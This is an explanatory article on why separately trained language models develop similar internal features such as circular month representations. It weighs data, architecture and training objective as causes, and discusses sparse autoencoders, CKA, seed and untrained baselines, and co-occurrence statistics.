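# Objective, data or architecture: what makes language models learn the same features

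## Features, similarity and the three candidate causes

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that start at random values. Nobody specifies how the network should represent words or ideas internally, yet separately trained networks from different organisations often develop similar representations, and researchers disagree about why.

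Several language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. Inside each model, a month corresponds to a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, studied OpenAI's GPT-2 small and Mistral AI's much larger Mistral 7B. In both models, when the twelve vectors are projected onto a suitably chosen plane, they lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, with December beside January. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same circle in Google's Gemma 2 2B and in word embeddings, a far simpler kind of model that assigns one fixed vector to each word and learns only from how often words appear near each other. They computed the word embeddings from English Wikipedia and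 left "May" out when choosing the plane, because the word's other meaning shifts its vector. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, report a similar pattern for colours, which a text-embedding model from OpenAI appears to encode as a cycle of hues.

The twelve points for the months form the same circle each time, although they could have formed a line from January to December or an unordered cloud. The cause may be the data, since how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. It may also be the architecture, if networks of this kind tend towards such arrangements, or the objective, if prediction requires one.

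### From text to activations

In most language models, a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, digits or punctuation marks. The developers fix the tokenizer before the main training begins. The model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's embedding. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and each embedding contains 2,304 numbers. A stack of layers, 26 in Gemma 2 2B, then transforms these vectors in turn. In most current designs, each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the running sum at each position in the text is called the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

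From the final vector at each position the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In next-token prediction, the training objective of most large language models, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Suppose the text runs "The month after February is March" and the model gives "March" a probability of one quarter. That token then contributes $\log 4$, or about 1.39, to the sum. A probability of one would contribute nothing. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, lowers this average in small steps over a very large body of text. The formula contains no term for months or circles, so any such structure must either help to lower the loss or come about as a by-product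 of the way the optimizer lowers it.

A feature is a property of the input that a model encodes in its activations, usually as a direction or a small subspace. For example, one direction might encode whether a text is in French, with the activation vector having a large component along it for French text and almost none for English. The months of the year form a circle, so they need a plane. Engels and colleagues count a feature as needing more than one dimension only if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they are independent, and a list of dog breeds might fail because no two breeds are active together. A circle passes because knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to two possible values, and both coordinates are usually nonzero.

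A circuit is the set of model components that together carry out a particular computation, such as finding the month six months after August. Finding the same feature in several models does not by itself establish that they use the same circuit. Engels and colleagues altered the circular representations of months in Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, and concluded that both models use the circles to answer questions of this kind. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, reached a different conclusion about the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. They found circles at the position of the month's name, but could not recover a circle for the answer at the position and layer where the model combines "six" with "August". There, they found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert to February. When they copied the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8="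 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This is strong evidence about the computation in that one model.

Engels and colleagues suggested that the ring of weekdays represents time continuously, with the late hours of a day shifted towards the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL and found seven separate states arranged in a ring. In Llama, clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and pushing the representation along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted. The models therefore share the arrangement of the named days, but the stretches between them may represent nothing.

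### Architectures and objectives

The architecture is the form of the network's computation. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, which use attention to move information between positions. At each position, a layer computes weights that sum to one for that position and every earlier one, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. This gives a Transformer direct access to every earlier position. A second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the vector at each position separately.

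A state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size, the state, and updates it with every token. In Mamba, a prominent family of such models, the update has the form

$$h_t = a(c_t)\circ h_{t-1} + b(c_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the state after token $t$, $c_t$ is a blend of the vectors of the last few tokens, and $\circ$ multiplies the two lists number by number. Because $a$ and $b$ depend on $c_t$, the rate at which old information fades varies with the text.

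The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an older recurrent network that also carries a memory of fixed size from token to token. Its gates, learned functions with values between 0 and 1, control how much of the memory to erase, how much new material to write and how much to pass on. The gates take the network's previous output as input, so an LSTM has to process a text one token at a time.

Any of these networks can in principle serve objectives other than next-token prediction:

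- Masked prediction hides some tokens and trains the model to recover them from the text on both sides.
- Diffusion training corrupts a text to a varying degree and trains the model to restore it, so that it can generate text by repeated restoration.
- Contrastive training draws together the vectors of inputs that belong together, such as two versions of one sentence, and pushes other pairs apart.

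### How researchers find a shared feature

A feature is shared if a specified matching test finds it in two or more separately trained models. The test is needed because random initialisation makes each model's internal coordinates arbitrary, so the 300th number in one model's vector need not correspond to the 300th in another's. Researchers use three main tools for matching, and none is enough alone.

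A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a property from a model's activations. For an activation vector $h$ it computes $w\cdot h + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are fitted to known labels. Karkada and colleagues trained probes to predict the number of a year from the embedding of its name, using 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 for training and the rest for testing. When the probe had as many dimensions as training examples, the training error vanished but the test error rose sharply, which is why only performance on unseen examples counts. If probes succeed in two models, both encode the property. But a probe finds only properties that someone has labelled, and its success doesn't show that the model uses them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) trained probes on one model to predict whether its answer to a reasoning problem would be correct,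 then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions the probes had found changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the answers, depending on the procedure. Such a weak signal is a poor basis for general claims, but it illustrates the difference between what a probe can read and what a model uses.

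A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x),$$

with training that minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1 .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, with weight $\lambda$, rewards the use of few directions at a time. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction, which researchers read as a feature, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ gives its strength. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used 24,576 directions for activations of 768 numbers. To match features between models A and B, they ran both models on the same million tokens and computed, for each feature $i$ of A,

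$$\rho_i = \max_j \ \mathrm{corr}\big(f_i^A, f_j^B\big),$$

the highest Pearson correlation between its activations and those of any feature of B. The score has a direction, since the best partner of a feature in A may itself have a better partner elsewhere in A.

SAEs add variation of their own. When Wang and colleagues trained two sets of SAEs on the same model, the average best correlation was 0.81, so a value well below 1 need not reflect any difference between the models. Features with correlations near 1 mostly respond to single tokens. More complex features often score between 0.3 and 0.8, because two of them can respond to the same theme with different strengths on different examples. Circular features are also hard to match. Engels and colleagues explain that two directions could span a circle's plane, but the sparsity penalty discourages having both active at once. The SAE is likely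 to cover the circle with many similar directions instead. Engels and colleagues found the circle of months only after grouping such directions, and a test that matches directions one by one could miss a shared circle that two SAEs have divided differently.

Whole-space scores skip individual features and ask how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs. The commonest is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations for $n$ inputs, one input per row, with the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

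$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This amounts to making, for each model, a table of the similarity between every pair of inputs, and then measuring how well the two tables agree on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating a model's coordinates leaves the score unchanged, and the two models may have vectors of different lengths. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is more local: for each input it takes the $k$ closest other inputs in each model, counts the fraction common to both lists, and averages.

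Both scores reduce thousands of dimensions to one number, so a high value does not show which features the models share, and a small shared feature may not noticeably affect it. A more serious problem with CKA is that it can be higher for untrained networks than for trained ones. In Usama and Chang's experiments, it was 0.864 for pairs of randomly initialised networks and only 0.612 for pairs of trained models. They infer that much of the similarity people have reported is architectural. It is equally possible that untrained networks preserve similarities already present in the prompts, such as a common format, and that CKA counts these in full. In either case, a high CKA score means little unless it is compared with the score of untrained networks.

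### Where the question comes from

The modern form of the question dates from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The last claim is the universality hypothesis. For example, they reported that every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully contained a family of units that respond to curves at different angles. They called all three claims speculative and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

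Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, went further. Their hypothesis is that networks with different objectives, training data and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that the convergence grows with scale. The name alludes to Plato's cave, with images and texts as shadows of one underlying world. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Language models that predicted text better also agreed better with vision models about which items are alike. They propose three causes:

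- Many tasks: fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so broader training leaves less room for models to differ.
- Large capacity: if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to come close to it.
- A bias towards simple solutions: deep networks favour simple fits to the data, and larger networks do so more strongly.

For one idealised family of contrastive learners they also derive the common endpoint mathematically.

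It is unclear how far models have converged. Agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a nearest-neighbour scale that runs to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong alignment with noise or weak alignment. Chance overlap is tiny when $k$ is small compared with the number of inputs, so 0.16 can be far above chance even though most neighbours differ. Usama and Chang compared 14 language models on reasoning problems and found more similarity on problems that most models failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), which is hard to reconcile with convergence on a correct picture of the world. CKA's faults weaken this result, but a nearest-neighbour score showed the same pattern. The pattern was reversed for mathematics.

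### The rival answers

The causes that Huh and colleagues list do not correspond one-to-one to the factors that an experimenter can change. "Many tasks" covers both the data and the objective, capacity belongs to the architecture, and the preference for simple solutions comes partly from the optimizer. Their hypothesis could therefore be true without showing which factor produces a given shared feature.

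According to the data account, the statistics of text determine the feature, and any reasonably capable learner will learn it. Karkada and colleagues defend a version of this view. Their best evidence is that the circle of months appears in word embeddings, which are learned without attention, an MLP or a next-token loss.

A second account attributes the shared features to the architecture and the optimizer. Many different sets of weights can fit the same text about equally well, and the network's inductive bias, its tendency toward some solutions over others, determines which one training reaches. Models with similar designs and training procedures would then reach similar solutions.

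The remaining candidate is the objective. A model trained to predict the next token must keep the distinctions that affect that prediction and may discard the rest. A different loss could require different distinctions, even with the same text and network.

More than one of these accounts can be true at once. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders (networks that compress an input and rebuild it) on word data from two text collections, and obtained calendar circles from both. The circles were already visible in the data. But they argue that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours solutions that exploit such shared structure, so here the pattern comes from the text and the training procedure makes the network more likely to adopt it. The tokenizer also matters, because it determines which units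 the statistics describe. Karkada and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly because it receives years as separate digits.

The circle of months alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. GPT-2, Mistral, Gemma and Llama are all Transformers trained to predict the next token on large text collections in which English is prominent, so we would expect a circle in all four under any of the three explanations. The word embeddings separate the explanations to some extent, because they show that co-occurrence statistics are enough to produce a circle in a very simple model. Testing whether the same statistics produce the circle in a Transformer requires experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed.

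## What it takes to show that one factor is the cause

Public language models are poorly suited to such experiments. Those that share a feature usually also have similar data, architectures and objectives, and where they differ, they differ in many ways at once. For example, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma have different training texts, tokenizers, widths and optimizer settings. If only one of them had a certain feature, comparing them would not show which difference was responsible.

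### What comparisons of public models can establish

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) made an early large comparison of this kind in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They took pairs of Transformers with a common tokenizer and matched each SAE feature in one model to the feature in the other whose activations correlated best with it. They then dropped feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and cases in which several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained. They tested whether the remaining features' directions were arranged the same way in both models using SVCCA, which measures how strongly the best-correlated linear combinations of two sets of vectors correlate. A middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B scored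 0.70, against 0.009 when features were paired at random. Features for calendar words scored 0.65 between two sizes of Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI, against 0.07 for random pairs.

The random pairs rule out chance, but they don't show which factor is the cause, because the two Pythia models have the same training data (the Pile), architecture and loss.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compared more varied models, from four developers and with four tokenizers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. It trained one SAE for all four, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model but shared feature numbers, so that feature 500 should respond to the same text in every model. Half the time during training, the 128 active features were selected using all four models jointly, and otherwise using one model chosen at random. The shared SAE explained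 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs for each model. When 128 features were selected separately for each model on the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four.

Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the loss rewards the SAE for reconstructing one model's activations from another's feature strengths. In a smaller test without that reward, the typical correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70. That is still high, but the test kept the joint voting, which could also raise the correlation. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a common dictionary of features can be learned for these models.

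Comparisons like this are more useful for excluding causes. If models share a feature despite having different tokenizers, no particular tokenizer is needed for it. Ognev and colleagues also fitted Qwen3.5-2B to the finished dictionary by training only a new encoder and decoder. Three of every four blocks in that model use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. The dictionary explained 97% as much of the variance in the model's activations as a dedicated SAE did, so most of the features probably do not need standard attention in every block. But this result does not exclude standard attention or next-token prediction as causes, because the remaining blocks use standard attention and the model was also trained to predict the next token.

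### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and interactions

A factor is necessary for a feature if the feature never appears without it, and sufficient if the feature always appears with it. Both claims hold only over a stated range of conditions. The word embeddings show that attention is not necessary for a circle of months, and that co-occurrence statistics are sufficient in at least one simple kind of learner.

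Two factors interact when the effect of changing one depends on the setting of the other. Take two invented corpora: letters, in which the sender's name appears at the top and again at the bottom, and recipes, which contain no names. Take also two invented networks, one that can use the whole text and one that sees only the last fifty words. The feature is the sender's name, which the activations must carry until the signature. It appears in only one of the four combinations (1 means present):

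| | Letters | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| **Network that sees the whole text** | 1 | 0 |
| **Network that sees the last fifty words** | 0 | 0 |

Within this grid, the letters and the long view are each necessary for the feature, and they are sufficient only together. A researcher who starts with both and replaces the letters with recipes will conclude that the data cause the feature. One who instead shortens the network's view will conclude that the architecture does, and both researchers will be right. Someone who starts with recipes and the short view and changes one factor at a time will find that neither matters.

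The share of the feature credited to the data depends on how we calculate it. If we start from the bottom right of the grid and change the corpus first, nothing happens until we also change the network, so the architecture gets all the credit. If we change the network first, the data get all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each factor half. Analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for dividing up such effects, gives a third to the data, a third to the architecture and a third to their interaction.

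If we add a third corpus, another collection of letters, the same method attributes 50% to the architecture, 25% to the data and 25% to the interaction, although both networks behave exactly as before. The percentages depend on the experimenter's choice of conditions as well as on the networks, so when factors interact like this, there is no single share due to data.

Researchers can answer the narrower question of whether the feature still appears when only the corpus changes. The answer may differ for another network, so a convincing experiment repeats the change in at least two settings. To test architecture in the same way, researchers can train different networks on the same text, as Wang and colleagues did with Pythia and Mamba.

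It is hard to change one factor while holding everything else fixed. A new architecture may need a different learning rate, and it may reach a worse loss after the same amount of training. If it lacks a feature, it may have learned less overall. Comparing the networks at equal loss removes that explanation, but then one of them may have been trained on more text. A new tokenizer also changes the data. Researchers therefore have to say which quantities they matched.

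### The seed baseline

Suppose a Transformer and an LSTM trained on the same text share 40% of their features. To interpret that figure, we need a seed baseline, which is the similarity between repeat runs that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. If two Transformers from such runs share 42% of their features, changing the architecture made almost no difference, but if they share 90%, it made a large one.

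Repeat runs can differ considerably, as Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found for Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. They took five runs of each size and compared the runs' next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_{s} p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

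where $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that two runs give to token $s$. It is zero when the runs agree exactly.

Little changed for about the first 16 training steps. The runs then became more alike until about step 256, while they learned how common each token is. They diverged until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, and then slowly converged again, with the larger models converging faster. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they started, even though their loss fell throughout.

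A seed baseline should therefore come from models of the same size at the same stage of training. The baseline also varies with the kind of word. The runs' predictions were most similar for frequent words and function words such as "the". For infrequent tokens, their predictions differed more by the end of training than those of untrained networks, which give every token nearly the same probability. These results concern predictions, but two networks could make identical predictions with different features, so a study of features needs its own seed baseline.

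SAEs add a further difficulty because they also start from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the SAE's seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize their total similarity, once using the encoder's vectors and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). By this test, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features, and two trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their 131,000.

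A study that finds 30% of features in common between two language models might therefore have found as much agreement as its method can detect. Training more SAEs helps only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight, and many of these were easy to interpret.

The overlap also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs with the ReLU and sparsity penalty described earlier overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input. Earlier work had found overlaps above 90% for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training raised the overlap and larger dictionaries lowered it.

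Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of training data by comparing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference long before their features matched. Accurate reconstruction is therefore no evidence that another run would find the same features.

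More data may not be enough, either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features if several conditions hold. One condition is that all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order. Circular features may break this condition, because SAEs can divide them differently. They cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues suggesting that this is common, because features that change with the seed tend to lie in small subspaces that do recur. If so, counting matched directions would understate what the models share.

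Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model, Pythia-70m, with different seeds. The average SVCCA between these SAEs at matching layers was only 0.376, well below the 0.70 they found between two different Gemma models. The Pythia SAEs were trained on just 100 million tokens, which probably explains much of the gap. The Gemma SAEs were trained for longer and came from a collection in which, according to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE started from the same seed. It is unclear whether sharing a seed raises agreement between models of different widths. Either way, the quality of the SAEs may have affected these scores more than the differences between the language models did.

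### The untrained baseline

The other comparison is with untrained networks. Usama and Chang report CKA scores of 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones, which appear to show that training makes models less alike.

The comparison is fair in that both figures cover the same 14 models and 800 problems. But Usama and Chang do not say which layers the figures cover, and the choice could reverse the result. Elsewhere they report 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, which is higher than the untrained figure. After the "decision layer", where a probe can first predict whether the answer will be correct, trained models scored only 0.274. An average over all layers would combine these very different values. Training may make the middle layers more alike and the late ones less alike, although Usama and Chang also report 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with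 0.274.

CKA has another weakness, which affects any study with more dimensions than inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that its chance level rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. Fill $X$ and $Y$ with independent random numbers of equal variance, for $n$ inputs and $d$ dimensions. The matrices have nothing to do with each other, but $Y^{\top}X$ has $d^2$ entries, and the square of each is about $n$ on average. These squares add up to about $nd^2$. The denominator of CKA is about $nd(n+d)$, so

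$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 800 inputs and the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, this gives 0.74 for two unrelated representations. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which lowers the figure, but unrelated representations could still score far above zero. Usama and Chang used the standard formula, and subtracting the mean, which they mention as a safeguard, does not remove this bias. The bias is worst in small samples, so the CKA of 0.912 that they report for the five problems every model solved is very weak evidence of similarity.

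Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling. They keep one model's activations in order, shuffle the other's so that each input has the wrong partner, and recompute the score many times. A high value from this shuffled distribution becomes the new zero, and they rescale the scores so that perfect agreement remains 1. The same procedure can correct for choosing the best-matching pair of layers. Gemma 2 2B and 9B have 26 and 42 layers, so there are 1,092 possible pairs, and the best of so many scores will be high partly by luck. After correction, the convergence Huh and colleagues had reported between vision and language models largely disappeared for global scores such as CKA. The models still agreed on which items are near neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

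Neighbour scores have a much lower chance level, $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.6% for five neighbours among 800 inputs. On this measure, Usama and Chang found 59.2% overlap between untrained networks and 43.5% between trained ones. The similarity of untrained networks is therefore real and not a result of the excess dimensions.

Similarities between the prompts themselves may explain it. An untrained Transformer gives every token a random vector, and its attention weights are nearly equal, so the activation at the end of a prompt is roughly an average over all the tokens before it. Prompts that share many words therefore have similar activations in any such network. The 800 problems come from four benchmarks with different wording and layout, and these differences alone could produce similar groupings in all 14 networks. Shuffling does not rule this out, because it also destroys the similarities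 that come from the prompts.

All 14 of Usama and Chang's models are Transformers, so their results cannot show that the similarity comes from the Transformer in particular. To show that, they would need untrained networks of another kind to score lower on the same prompts. Subtracting the untrained score of 0.864 from the trained score of 0.612 also doesn't measure how much similarity the models learned. Training may replace agreement based on common words with agreement based on meaning, so the total may fall even as the models learn many of the same features.

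The untrained baseline is more informative for a particular feature than for overall similarity. The vectors for the months are random before training, so March is no more likely to lie next to April than next to October. If the months form a circle in calendar order in two trained models, both models must have learned that arrangement, whatever their overall CKA was before training.

An SAE feature with a clear meaning may reflect the text that passes through the network rather than anything the network has learned. Lan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on randomised Transformers found features about as interpretable as those of trained models, though the features from randomised models tended to respond to single tokens. Lan and colleagues compared a trained Pythia-70m with a randomised copy and found very little similarity, with only 1% of feature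 pairs passing their filters. However, with their own SAEs, the filters usually kept just 2 to 4% of pairs even between trained models. Lan and colleagues also did not compare two randomised models with each other, which would show how many features models share without any training.

### Shared features and shared computation

A feature that passes both baselines may still affect the output differently in different models. For example, if two networks with two linear layers, $y = W_2W_1x$, have the same $W_1$ but different $W_2$, they represent every input identically but produce different outputs. Networks with the same outputs can also have different representations. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$ changes the representation between the layers but not the output.

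Usama and Chang's models appear to fit the first pattern. CKA averaged 0.875 before the decision layer and 0.274 after it, and it fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. The models seem to encode problems in similar ways and then process them differently. But the probe used to locate the decision layer is weak, so the layer's exact position is uncertain.

Their deletion experiment, described earlier, tested more directly whether models use the directions that predict a correct answer. Deleting these directions changed 1.5% of answers on the problems that all 14 models solved, but there were only five such problems. On problems that at least ten models solved, it changed 5.5% of answers, with a range of 3 to 7% across eight models. Both figures suggest that the models hardly use these directions to produce their answers. A signal that a problem is easy, for example, may predict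 success without helping to solve the problem. The result does not show that models make equally little use of other shared features.

Ognev and colleagues found a similar gap for individual features. Scores for how well a description fits the texts that activate a feature correlated at about 0.9 between models, while scores for how well it fits the feature's effect on the output correlated at 0.37 to 0.46. Researchers testing what causes shared features should therefore state whether they are studying the representation or how the model uses it, since a change of architecture could preserve one and alter the other.

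### What each account predicts

The accounts predict different results when an experimenter changes one factor. In the table, a feature "stays" if it remains as similar as it is between two seeds, and "goes" if its similarity falls to the level of untrained networks. Results between the two are likely in practice. The last row covers cases like that of the letters and recipes.

| Main cause of the feature | Change the text | Change the architecture or optimizer | Change the objective | Change the tokenizer |
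|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text statistics** | Goes or changes shape when the relevant statistics change; stays if they do not | Stays, if the new network learns the text equally well | Stays, if the new loss depends on the same statistics | Changes only where new tokens alter the statistics |
| **Architecture and optimizer** | Stays, even when the relevant statistics change | Goes or changes shape | Stays | Stays |
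| **Objective** | Stays, if prediction still needs the same distinction | Stays | Goes when the new loss no longer rewards the distinction | Stays, unless new tokens change what the model has to predict |
| **Tokenizer** | Stays, if the text is still cut in the same way | Stays | Stays | Goes or changes shape |
| **Interaction of two factors** | Depends on the other settings | Depends on the other settings | Depends on the other settings | Depends on the other settings |

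## Geometry that word statistics alone predict

If the statistics of text determine a feature, we should be able to calculate its shape from a corpus without training a language model. Karkada and colleagues did this for months, years and US states. They derived coordinates for each word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Their derivation is the strongest argument that data explains why language models learn the same features.

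### From word counts to vectors

Raw counts are a poor measure of association because common words appear near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of nearby word pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the shares of each word on its own. Suppose we collect a billion pairs, and "ski" is the first word in one pair out of 10,000 and "December" the second word in two out of 10,000. If the words were independent, we would expect them to meet in 20 pairs. If they meet in 60, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. If they meet in only 10, the PMI is $-0.69$.

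Word2vec, a widely used word-embedding algorithm, goes through a corpus, aligning the vectors of words that occur together and pushing apart those of unrelated words. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, given enough dimensions, the best solution to its loss reproduces the table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values up to a constant, even though word2vec never builds that table.

In practice the vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can only approximate the table. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler approximation that trains and performs very similarly, and solved it exactly. The problem amounts to minimising

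$$\lVert WW^{\top}-M^{\star}\rVert_F^2,\qquad M^{\star}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

where each row of $W$ is one word's vector. The inner product of two word vectors therefore approximates the words' entry in $M^{\star}$. This matrix is close to PMI for moderate associations, but its entries stay between $-2$ and 2, whereas the PMI of two words that never meet is minus infinity. For "ski" and "December" in the example, $M^{\star}$ is exactly 1.

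Factorising a matrix means splitting it into a product such as $WW^{\top}$, and the best factorisation uses the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector of $M^{\star}$ is a list of numbers, one per word, that changes only in scale when multiplied by $M^{\star}$, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. The model keeps the eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each one is its entry in that eigenvector multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue, so finding the eigenvectors is enough to predict how the months are arranged.

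### Why the months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March are as strongly associated as June and August, or November and January. Each row of the months' table therefore contains the same numbers as the row above, shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant, and sines and cosines are always eigenvectors of it. This is because multiplying a wave by the matrix replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, using the same weights at every position, which changes the wave's height but not its frequency.

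A year of four seasons is small enough to work by hand. Let each season have an association of 1.0 with itself, 0.2 with each neighbour and $-0.6$ with the opposite season. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.2&-0.6&0.2\\0.2&1.0&0.2&-0.6\\-0.6&0.2&1.0&0.2\\0.2&-0.6&0.2&1.0\end{pmatrix}.$$

It has four eigenvectors:

- $(1,1,1,1)$, with eigenvalue $1.0+0.2-0.6+0.2=0.8$
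- $(1,0,-1,0)$, a cosine over the year, with eigenvalue $1.0+0.6=1.6$
- $(0,1,0,-1)$, the matching sine, also with eigenvalue 1.6
- $(1,-1,1,-1)$, with eigenvalue $1.0-0.2-0.6-0.2=0$

The cosine and sine have the largest eigenvalues, so they give the leading coordinates. After we scale each eigenvector to length one and multiply by $\sqrt{1.6}$, the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, with spring at $(0.89, 0)$, summer at $(0, 0.89)$, autumn at $(-0.89, 0)$ and winter at $(0, -0.89)$. The constant eigenvector adds 0.45 to every season in a third dimension, which disappears when we subtract the mean. With that coordinate included, the inner product of spring and autumn is $-0.8+0.2=-0.6$, as it should be.

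The symmetry guarantees waves, but the slowest waves, which form the circle, have the largest eigenvalue only if association also falls with distance, as it does for real months. If we swap the values for neighbouring and opposite seasons, so that neighbours have $-0.6$ and opposites 0.2, the alternating pattern has the largest eigenvalue, 2.4, and the leading coordinate separates spring and autumn from summer and winter.

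Twelve months work the same way. If $C(d)$ is the association between months $d$ apart, a wave that completes $k$ cycles a year has the eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k=\sum_{d=0}^{11}C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}.$$

The wave with $k=1$ gives the circle. The next, with $k=2$, goes up and down twice a year and bends the circle into the saddle shape of a Pringles crisp. Earlier studies had seen this shape in three-dimensional plots of language models' activations.

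### Years, places and analogies

Historical years run in a line without wrapping round. Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two years decays exponentially with the gap between them, and prove that the coordinates are again waves, though they no longer complete whole numbers of cycles. The slowest wave rises over most of the period. The next is high in the middle and low at both ends, or the reverse, so plotting the two against each other gives an open, horseshoe-shaped curve. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes and add ripples to the curve.

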